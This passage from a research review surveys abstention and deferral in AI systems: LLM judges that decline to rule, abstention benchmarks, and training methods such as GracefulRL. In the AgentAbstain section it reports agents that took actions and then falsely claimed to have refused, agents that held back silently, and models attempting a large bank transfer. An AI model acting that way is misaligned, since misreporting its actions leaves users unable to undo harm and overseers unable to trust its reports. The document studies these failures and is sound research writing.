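Evaluations can also use the same word under different rules. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim and counts a substantive absence of evidence as refutation. It uses "uncertain" only for claims with relevant evidence that doesn't settle them. A claim with no evidence behind it would be refuted under that scheme but unresolved under Srivastava's, so the two schemes' shares of unresolved claims are not comparable.

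### What applies in the meantime

The hospital has to treat patients while the claim about Rule A is unresolved. The usual default is to keep the old system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes the same default for AI agents that suggest changes to their own instructions or tools. An inconclusive test leaves the old version in place, but the log records the result separately from a rejection because the update may deserve another test.

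In Lonkar's simulation, this cautious procedure never adopted a harmful update, whereas a procedure that trusted a strongly biased evaluator adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. However, the cautious procedure missed many real improvements when it had less data. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 more to check the evaluator for bias, it adopted only 53% to 76% of them. With 20,000 of each, it adopted them all. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent.

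Keeping the old system is cautious only if that system is acceptable. Suppose the hospital currently uses the classifier alone. The test refuted the 8% claim for that system. If the hospital rejected Rule A because its claim is unresolved, it would keep a system that made 26 more errors than Rule A on the same scans.

The hospital can avoid this mistake by testing the claim its decision depends on. If it is choosing between Rule A and the classifier alone, that claim is that Rule A makes fewer errors, and the same 1,000 scans support it. The two systems differ only on the 200 deferred scans, where the classifier made 76 errors and the radiologist made 50. If they never erred on the same scan, they disagreed on 126 scans, and the radiologist was right on 76 of those. If neither were better, a result at least this favourable to the radiologist would occur just over 1% of the time. If they shared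 some errors, it would be rarer still. Rule A is therefore a justified improvement even though nobody has shown that it meets the 8% limit, and Rule B is a better choice than either if the hospital can use it.

A limited release is often possible as well. Under Srivastava's rules, a system cannot go into full use while a claim connected to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It can run under restrictions, but these must include a tested safeguard outside the model that prevents the harm. Giving the refund agent only 5% of customer requests reduces the number of people affected but doesn't make any one request safer, so the hypothetical pilot also relies on the server check. Permission for the pilot expires after 30 days.

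A limited release can also provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, such as how the system performs under a normal workload. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance when to stop the release and forbidding the agent to change itself during the trial, since the results would otherwise describe a different version. Restoring the old version does not undo a payment or a wrong diagnosis, so actions with lasting effects need stricter limits from the start. Palia and colleagues add that a named person should accept the remaining uncertainty and explain why it is tolerable.

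### What a useful deferral contains

"Further review is needed" is a poor reason for withholding a conclusion because it doesn't tell the next person what to do. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) measured how often a language model wrote such deferrals. The model judged 300 invented banking cases under a written policy and could defer a case for human review. The researchers scored each deferral on whether it named concrete details, explained why those details prevented a decision and stated what would resolve the case. They classed 27% of the deferrals as empty for scoring too low on details or explanation. The model deferred few cases, so this figure is imprecise.

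Adding fixed rules outside the model reduced the share of empty deferrals to 7.4%. One rule defers any case with less than 15% of the required information and states the threshold and what is missing. These automatic deferrals receive full marks by design. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote were empty, so the rules lowered the share by replacing the model's explanations, not by improving them. The scoring relied on text-analysis rules and did not test whether human reviewers could resolve the cases faster.

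A report on an unresolved claim about a system can use the same three elements. For Rule A, the hospital could report that 74 errors in 1,000 scans are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.9%, above the 8% limit. It could add that a new test would need about 5,600 scans if the observed rate held, or that it will continue the present test with a method that accounts for repeated checks of the results. If the hospital is about to replace its scanners, it should instead request labelled scans from the new machines, because 5,600 more from the old ones would not resolve a claim about the new ones.

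## When should an automated judge decline to rule on an answer?

The hospital can count errors because it eventually learns the right label for every scan. Many tests of language models have no such labels. Suppose the clinic also uses a language model to answer patients' written questions and wants to know how many of 1,000 answers are correct. Nobody has time to check them all, so the clinic uses a second language model as a judge. Some judges mark a single answer correct or incorrect, while others compare two answers and pick the better one.

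Some of an automated judge's mistakes are systematic. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own writing. A judge that may decline to rule is a selective predictor, with a coverage and a selective risk. But its rulings are also the evidence used to evaluate another model. Each refusal reduces that evidence, and if the judge declines too often, the evaluation may have to end without a verdict.

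### A threshold for agreement with people

Most current work builds on the method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). The judge compares two answers, and its ruling counts as right if it matches the choice of most human annotators. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and the judge declines enough pairs to reach it. The study's judge models are long out of date, so its coverage figures are a poor guide to current judges, but the method does not depend on the model.

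The probability that a judge assigns to its own choice is the obvious confidence score, but it can be poorly calibrated. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with people on 72.4% of pairs of chat answers, and this score had an expected calibration error of 21.7%. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave nearly the same error, 21.5%.

Jung and colleagues replaced this score with "simulated annotators". For each of *N* people, the prompt shows the judge a few of that person's past choices and asks which answer the same person would prefer now. The confidence score is the highest average probability,

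*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) Σⱼ *p*(*y* | *x*, examples from person *j*).

If five simulated annotators give the first answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the judge picks that answer with a confidence of 0.68, the average of the five. Measuring confidence this way lowered GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 9.5%. The error also fell to 11.3% when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement did not come from imitating real people.

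Jung and colleagues set the threshold with the exact binomial bound and fixed testing order that classifiers use, with 500 labelled pairs and a 10% chance of missing the target. They arranged three judges in a cascade from cheapest to strongest, so a pair goes without a ruling only if all three decline. They calibrated each judge on the pairs that the earlier ones had declined, and gave each a third of the 10%. If every judge's error rate is within the limit, the cascade's is too, because it is a weighted average of theirs.

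They tested the cascade on pairs of summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rules on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with an uncalibrated threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that just met the target on the labelled pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

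The third method had almost the same coverage as the cascade but missed the target in more than half of the runs, because it did not account for chance variation in the labelled pairs.

The guarantee depends on new pairs resembling the labelled ones, which is doubtful when the judge is evaluating a new model. Jung and colleagues therefore calibrated the cascade on answers from some chat models and tested it on answers from others. It still met a 90% target in 90.7% of runs, but ruled on only 31.8% of the pairs.

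The simulated annotators are also expensive. On a collection of real chats with a target of 85%, using five of them gave 63.2% coverage and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Using only one gave 60.9% coverage and cost about two thirds as much as that single GPT-4 pass.

*SCOPE* uses a score that takes less computation. It asks the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, and much of the apparent confidence disappears. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, this score ranked rulings better than simulated annotators did.

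*SCOPE* gives a weaker guarantee, though. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues limit the chance that any one calibration set gives a bad threshold. With a 10% limit, *SCOPE* can accept a threshold after ten error-free rulings, while the binomial bound at 95% confidence needs 29. The observed error rate for *SCOPE* averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, so many runs were probably above 10%. A clinic that calibrates its judge only once has good reason to prefer the stronger guarantee.

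*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for judges covered only comparisons of two answers, and extends them to larger sets.

### Searching before declining

A judge may be unsure only because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, study judges that see a factual question and one answer, without a reference answer, and rule "true" or "false". The uncertainty of a ruling is the entropy of those two probabilities. The procedure has two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

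1. The judge rules from memory. If its uncertainty is at most *t*₁, the ruling stands.
2. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge rules again. If its uncertainty is now at most *t*₂, the new ruling stands.
3. Otherwise, the judge declines.

To choose the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues ran both kinds of ruling on 1,000 questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted rulings and the errors among them, then calculated a 95% upper bound on the error rate. They picked the pair that accepted the most rulings while keeping the bound within the limit.

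The table shows results for one judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, with an error limit of 20%. The first column of figures gives its error rate when it always searches and never declines.

| Question set | Errors without declining | Coverage from memory | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 12% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 16% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
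| NQ-Open | 21% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The last column addresses a gap in the guarantee. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches up to a million pairs. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a version with a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. With a million pairs and 1,000 accepted rulings, the correction requires an observed error rate below about 13.5% instead of 18%. The judge meets this limit on PopQA without declining any answers, but it has to decline most answers on NQ-Open and HotpotQA.

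Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same rulings, so they use the uncorrected version for their main results. Its average error rate stayed within the limit in every test. That is reassuring, but an average doesn't show how often a single calibration would break the limit. The proof also doesn't support the higher coverage figures obtained without the correction.

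A compromise would be to choose both thresholds on half of the labelled questions and calculate the bound on the other half. No correction would be necessary, because the thresholds would be fixed before the test. With 500 accepted rulings, an observed error rate of about 17% would be low enough.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the search results. Badshah and colleagues tested two other conditions, one in which the judge reviewed its own ruling and one that used the search prompt with no results in it. On HotpotQA, coverage was 5% from memory, 7% after the review, 57% with the empty search prompt and 74% with real results. On TriviaQA, it was 59%, 60%, 83% and 100%. By these figures, most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the new wording alone, although Badshah and colleagues credit the evidence. The search prompt includes an instruction to use best judgement if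 the results are inconclusive, and perhaps this makes the judge's probabilities a better guide to its errors. A clinic should try the wording before it pays for searches.

Search results can also make a judge less sure. Uncertainty rose on 14% to 29% of the questions, most often on HotpotQA and NQ-Open, where results were only partly relevant or conflicted. The second threshold is meant to catch such cases. Search results also change over time. But when Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later with the old thresholds, the error rate stayed within the limit and coverage on HotpotQA fell only from 74% to 72%.

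Coverage also depends on how researchers decide which rulings are errors. Here, another language model compared each answer with the reference answers. When the researchers instead required an exact text match, the coverage of a larger judge on NQ-Open fell from 81% to 11%, because many correct answers use different words from the reference.

### Ruling without evidence

A confidence threshold helps only if the judge rules less often when evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested whether judges do this, using two models from one family, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. In one condition, each claim came with the fact-checkers' evidence and some passages about other claims. In the other, it came only with passages about other claims, so the expected response was "not enough information".

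| | 9-billion judge | 27-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claims ruled on, with evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Right among those rulings | 75% | 81% |
| Claims ruled on, evidence withheld | 43 | 21 |
| Rulings that matched the fact-checkers', evidence withheld | 27 | 17 |

The 43 and 21 rulings are not all mistakes. A model may have learned a claim in training, and a passage about one claim is sometimes relevant to another. But a reader who believes a ruling rests on the supplied evidence would be misled even when the ruling is right.

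The two judges were about equally sensitive to the evidence and differed mainly in how willing they were to rule. Withholding the evidence cut the odds of a ruling by a factor of about 12.5 for both, from 203:97 to 43:257 for the smaller judge and from 146:154 to 21:279 for the larger. The larger judge ruled less often even when it had the evidence, so its lower rate of rulings without evidence does not show that it was better at noticing what was missing. Its caution also made it less accurate on the 300 claims with evidence. It was right on 156 of them and the smaller judge on 186, counting "not enough information" as right when that was the correct answer. The researchers had developed the prompts with the smaller model, which may have favoured it.

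Some refusals are hard to call wrong. One claim was that two men, identified by name, were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not include the men's names. The smaller judge ruled that the evidence supported the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The larger judge declined to rule because the names were missing, and the prompt did require evidence for the whole claim. The designers of such a test have to decide what counts as enough evidence before they count refusals as errors.

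Requiring a judge to quote evidence doesn't solve the problem of ruling without relevant evidence. The study also tested a procedure in which some copies of a model quote evidence and another copy checks what each quotation shows. With the evidence withheld, the 9-billion-parameter version of this procedure still ruled on 38 claims. One was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, which it rejected because a passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both single judges declined to rule on that claim.

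A judge can decline only if its instructions allow it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that score answers about images, at first required a number for every answer, including ones the researchers had made impossible to assess properly. When they added "N/A" as an option, some judges chose it for more than half of certain kinds of input.

### What declined answers do to the score

Suppose the clinic's judge rules on 800 of the 1,000 answers to patients and finds 640 correct. The reported score is 80%, counting only the answers with a ruling. The share of all 1,000 answers that are correct could be anywhere from 64%, if all 200 declined answers are wrong, to 84%, if they are all right. The score therefore does not settle whether at least 75% of all the answers are correct.

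These limits assume that every ruling is right. If the judge's guarantee allows 10% of its rulings to be wrong, up to 80 of the 800 may be. The number of correct answers among the 800 could then be as low as 560, if all 80 errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, or as high as 720, if they were all correct answers that it rejected. Adding the declined answers widens the range to between 56% and 92%.

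Testing more answers would not narrow the range if the judge kept declining a fifth of them, for the same reason that more scans could not reveal a classifier's counterfactual score. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) suggests using other records to narrow such ranges. For example, if a customer leaves no rating, a language model may find clues to it in the chat transcript.

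The answers a judge declines to rule on can differ from the rest. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a constructed example. A judge's reliability is unknown on 20% of an AI agent's tasks, and successes on the other tasks make up 44.5% of all tasks, so the true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from the agent's shorter runs gives 43.1%, which is below the possible range, while the true rate is 52.5%.

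Judges do not decline at random. In the study by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of people chose the majority's answer on pairs the judges ruled on, compared with 82% on pairs the judges declined. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which examines judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene, found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and measures and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Abstention can also mean that judges' accuracy is measured on different numbers of cases. One comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) bases accuracy on 208 cases for one judge, 202 for another and 225 for those that could not abstain.

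Dropping the hard cases can reverse a ranking. Suppose the clinic compares two models on 800 ordinary questions and 200 hard ones, and the judge declines all the hard ones but makes no errors on the rest:

| | Right on ordinary questions | Right on hard questions | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 800 with a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 720 | 120 | 84% | 90% |
| Model Y | 736 | 40 | 77.6% | 92% |

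Model X is better overall, but Model Y has the higher reported score. Comparing them only on questions where the judge ruled on both would not help, because the reported scores already come from those same 800 questions.

A model can also gain from being hard to check. If it gets 700 answers right and 300 wrong, and the judge declines to rule on 200 of the wrong ones because their reasoning is too hard to follow, the model's score rises from 70% to 87.5%. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a mathematics benchmark where models write questions, answer them and look for errors in each other's answers. An answer loses if the judges agree that it is too unclear to check.

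The judges in this benchmark rule only on a specific complaint, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof, which is easier than checking the whole proof. If the judges don't all agree, people review the complaint. If people can't settle it either, the researchers leave the case out of the ranking and analyse it separately.

The clinic could also refuse to rank models whose possible scores overlap. Ameur and colleagues place one model above another only if its lowest possible score is higher than the other's highest. Model X could score anywhere from 72% to 92% and Model Y from 73.6% to 93.6%, so this rule does not rank one above the other. In 1,000 simulations, the ranges of ranks it produced always contained every model's true rank, while ranking models by the midpoints of their score ranges never gave the full correct order.

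To get a ranking, the clinic needs labels for some of the declined answers. Suppose a doctor checks a random 50 of the 200 answers that the judge declined in the first example and finds 20 correct. The estimate for all 200 is 80 correct, which brings the total to 720 in 1,000, or 72%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 74%, so 50 labels narrow a range of 20 points to about 5, provided the judge's rulings are right.

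The doctor should therefore check a random sample of those rulings too, because a judge may be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Such judges would give too low a score to an agent that works slowly.

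In a partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every score with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. A random human audit of each agent's runs kept the average error below 0.3 points. The audit starts with an estimate of each run's chance of success, based on the judge's ruling and features such as the run's length. People then label a random sample of runs. If they check one run in ten, each gap between label and estimate counts ten times.

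## Do language models hold back, or ask, when evidence is missing?

A language model that answers patients' questions faces the same choice as a judge that can decline to rule. If a patient asks whether a new drug is safe with their other tablets but doesn't name them, the model can guess, say it doesn't know, or ask which tablets they take.

### Who applies the threshold?

Developers can make a language model withhold an answer in two ways. The model can answer every question and attach a confidence to each answer, while a separate rule discards answers whose confidence is below a cut-off. Or the model itself can reply "I don't know".

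*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains a model to output a numerical confidence with each answer, so that an external cut-off can remove low-confidence answers. The reward for each answer depends on how its confidence ranks within a batch. In a batch of four, the reward for the most confident answer is 2.08 if it is right and −2.08 if it is wrong, while the reward for the least confident is only 0.25 or −0.25. These are the weights that errors have in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), so training pushes wrong answers towards the bottom of the ranking.

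An outside rule can only respond to what its score measures. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a language model to split a scientific question into conditions its answer depends on. A second model then scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition. For example, the question might be whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children. The evidence strongly supports the condition that the drug lowers blood pressure, with a gap of 0.95, but contains nothing about children. The answer is still "yes" with a confidence of 0.95, because one supported condition is enough if no other is contradicted. Any cut-off below 0.95 would let this answer through despite the missing evidence about children.

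Allahyar and colleagues at Fastino Labs built GLiDE, a model that picks one answer from a list. For knowledge questions, they add "I don't know" to the list as an ordinary option. GLiDE learns most of its answers from other models, but the training targets for this option come from its own earlier confidence. This makes sense because another model's uncertainty reflects gaps in that model's knowledge, and GLiDE's gaps may be different.

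If a confidence threshold is applied outside the model, a user can change it at any time and use a calibration set to bound the error rate. But training largely determines how cautious a model is when it decides for itself whether to refuse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that models trained with one fixed penalty for errors can't adapt to users who want more or less caution. However, a model that writes its own refusals can explain what is missing. It can also stop partway through a multi-step task, where there may be no single answer to assign a confidence to.

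### What is a blank worth?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average.

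Suppose the clinic tests two models on 1,000 questions. Both answer 700 correctly. The first leaves the other 300 blank, while the second guesses on them and gets 60 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score if an error costs 0 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Guessing | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 40 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false statements.

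They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for each wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when *p* is below it. A blank scores 0, so the model should answer only if *p* is above *t*, a rule of the same form as Chow's. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

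Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Without a stated penalty, no imperfect model is best in every case, because how much a model should guess depends on the size of the penalty. With a stated penalty, one model can adjust its behaviour and do well at every threshold. They also want the most influential benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a few separate tests of truthfulness would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Some exams for people use or have used such penalties, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT.

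### Is scoring the whole explanation?

The argument shows how to maximise a score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks, because developers can reward something else in training. Kalai and colleagues trace the first falsehoods to an earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model will state false birthdays at least 20% of the time straight after this stage. They argue that later training doesn't remove such errors because of how models are scored.

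A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of being right on questions it gets right only 60% of the time. With *t* = 0.75, it answers and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. The model also may not follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* notes that an earlier attempt to train models on targets in the prompt failed to make them behave differently at different targets.

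Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single penalty treats all errors alike, whether a wrong birthday or a wrong dose. Their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") also leave out replies that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question.

A different objection is that a model may contain information that a question is unanswerable but still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it computes a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. They took the highest score for any word that starts an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that starts a refusal. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

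On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the margin reflected whether a question could be answered. But it was still zero or positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the margin to individual parts of the network and found that parts in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, while parts in later layers pushed against one, often too weakly to change the outcome.

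Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. The evidence only partly supports that, because the margin puts about one pair in five in the wrong order and may reflect the wording of a question more than any estimate of what the model knows. Still, a small program trained on the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more often than the margin did.

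*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Both findings are compatible with what Kalai and colleagues argue, since rewards for guessing could have taught the models to override the signal. But they suggest that a model may need practice in acting on its uncertainty as well as better estimates of it.

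### Tests with unanswerable questions

An ordinary benchmark can't show whether a model abstains when it should, because all its questions have answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. They tested 20 models, all now old, and found that larger models did little better. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers.

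More recent work on small and medium-sized open models finds the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the versions without reasoning training.

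The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. They tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. People in a small experiment spent about the same time on both kinds, and they recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw an example of each kind of question and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a free reply.

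Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes reasoning that continues after the text has made clear whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

### Agents that act too soon

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm before it gives any answer. A traveller might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If it cancels first and then finds no window seat, the traveller has already lost the original booking.

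In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other is identical except for one change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree about a document's date. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. A model that chooses at random whether to act can't score above 25% on average.

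| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, have nearly the same overall score. Gemini completes more tasks, while Claude is the only one of the 17 models that is better at abstaining than at acting. Developers have since released newer models. Abstention improved between generations by 13 points in the Claude family and 22 points in the Gemini family, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at abstaining than older ones.

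Agents were best at recognising that they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs right, and worst when records conflicted, at 28%. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool, so more searching would not have prevented them.

Liu and colleagues sort the results of the tasks that called for abstention by what the agent did and what it reported:

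- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and explained that it was refusing or needed clarification.
- In 17.8%, it held back but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused.

The last group is small but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to undo anything. The main score counts the second group as failures, although those agents did no direct damage. Three models also tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, and only an insufficient balance in the simulated account stopped them.

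### Training a model to give up

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, directly change the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A success earns 1, an error 0, and a fallback *c*, a number between 0 and 1. The fallback can be "I don't know" or a safe action, such as restoring a database to its earlier state.

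For a single question, these rewards create the same incentives as Kalai and colleagues' penalty when *t* = *c*. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. Adding *t*/(1 − *t*) to each score and multiplying by 1 − *t* gives 1, *t* and 0.

#### Why ordinary training can collapse

The usual method, called policy gradient, maximises the average reward,

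P(success) + *c* · P(fallback).

This describes the desired behaviour but can be a poor guide for training. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model solves 10% of the problems it attempts. Attempting earns 0.1 on average and falling back earns 0.4, so training favours falling back, even on problems the model could have learned to solve. The model then makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from.

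This habit is then hard to reverse through training. Arora and colleagues prove that each update shrinks at least in proportion to the share of attempts that don't end in the dominant outcome. If the model falls back 99.9% of the time, each update is at most a thousandth of the largest possible size.

They showed the effect with a small network that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square. Every maze had a solution. With *c* at 0.3 or higher, one standard method soon retreated every time. With *c* at 0.1 it almost stopped retreating, and at 0.2 it made some progress but soon levelled off. A useful result therefore depended on choosing *c* from a narrow range, which would differ for another task or model.

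#### The changed objective

Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − *c*) · ln P(success) + *c* · ln(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective stays steep when success becomes rare and keeps pushing the model strongly back towards solving the task.

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and ten attempts at one problem produce one success, six fallbacks and three errors. Each method gives every attempt a weight and subtracts the average weight. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In ordinary training, the weight is the reward. In GracefulRL, the successes share a weight of 0.6 and all attempts without an error share a weight of 0.4. (The real algorithm adds a small constant that makes the weights less extreme.)

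| Outcome | Attempts | Ordinary training | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Fallback | 6 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Error | 3 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

In this example, one of the ten attempts succeeded, which shows that the model can solve the problem. Ordinary training still makes falling back more likely, while GracefulRL makes it less likely. If none of the attempts had succeeded, with seven fallbacks and three errors, GracefulRL would have made falling back more likely. With GracefulRL, no one has to label which problems are too hard.

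The policy that maximises the changed objective doesn't always earn the highest average reward. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and a model solves a certain kind of problem in half of its attempts. Attempting earns 0.5 on average and falling back earns 0.8, so a model that maximises average reward would never attempt such a problem. The changed objective is highest when the model attempts such problems 40% of the time, which means it gets 20% of them wrong but continues to practise them.

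#### Results

Arora and colleagues trained small versions of the open model Qwen3 on mathematics problems with five instructions, each with its own value of *c*, that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a hard competition for school students, the most cautious instruction (*c* = 0.8) reduced the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The baseline was trained with rewards for success alone, so the result is direct evidence that rewards affect how much a model guesses.

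The cautious model still answered too often by its own standard of *c* = 0.8, which means that it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Since 79.1% of the original answers were wrong, at most 20.9% were right, and at most 17.8% were right after the drop. At least a third of the cautious model's answers were therefore wrong. With 8.9 errors per 100 questions and the matching penalty of 4 points for each, it would earn at most 17.8 − 4 × 8.9 = −17.8 points. That is far better than the −295.5 points for guessing every time, but worse than the 0 points for always replying "I don't know".

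GracefulRL also did better than an outside threshold applied to a model that had learned to state a calibrated confidence. The researchers tried many thresholds, and at both model sizes GracefulRL got more answers right for the same or a lower error rate. However, the comparison model had problems. After a certain point in training, its calibration on AIME improved while its accuracy fell, and the smaller version used only three confidence values on the training problems.

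Arora and colleagues tested whether the mathematics model's caution carries over to other subjects, using 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A comparable Qwen3 model without this training scored 0.590.

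This shows that the instruction works outside mathematics, but the score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on this mix of questions. AbstentionBench counts abstention as wrong whenever a question has an answer, even if the question is too hard for the model. GracefulRL trains models to abstain on such questions, so the benchmark penalises some of what they were trained to do.

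In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding caution even increased the share of boards cleared. A model with *c* = 0.5 cleared 77.4% of the boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 6.0%. A model rewarded only for clearing the board cleared 67.4% and made one of those errors on 17.0%. It made most of its errors late in the game, when it had nothing to lose by gambling. Arora and colleagues suspect that the cautious model reached safer positions from which it could finish more often.

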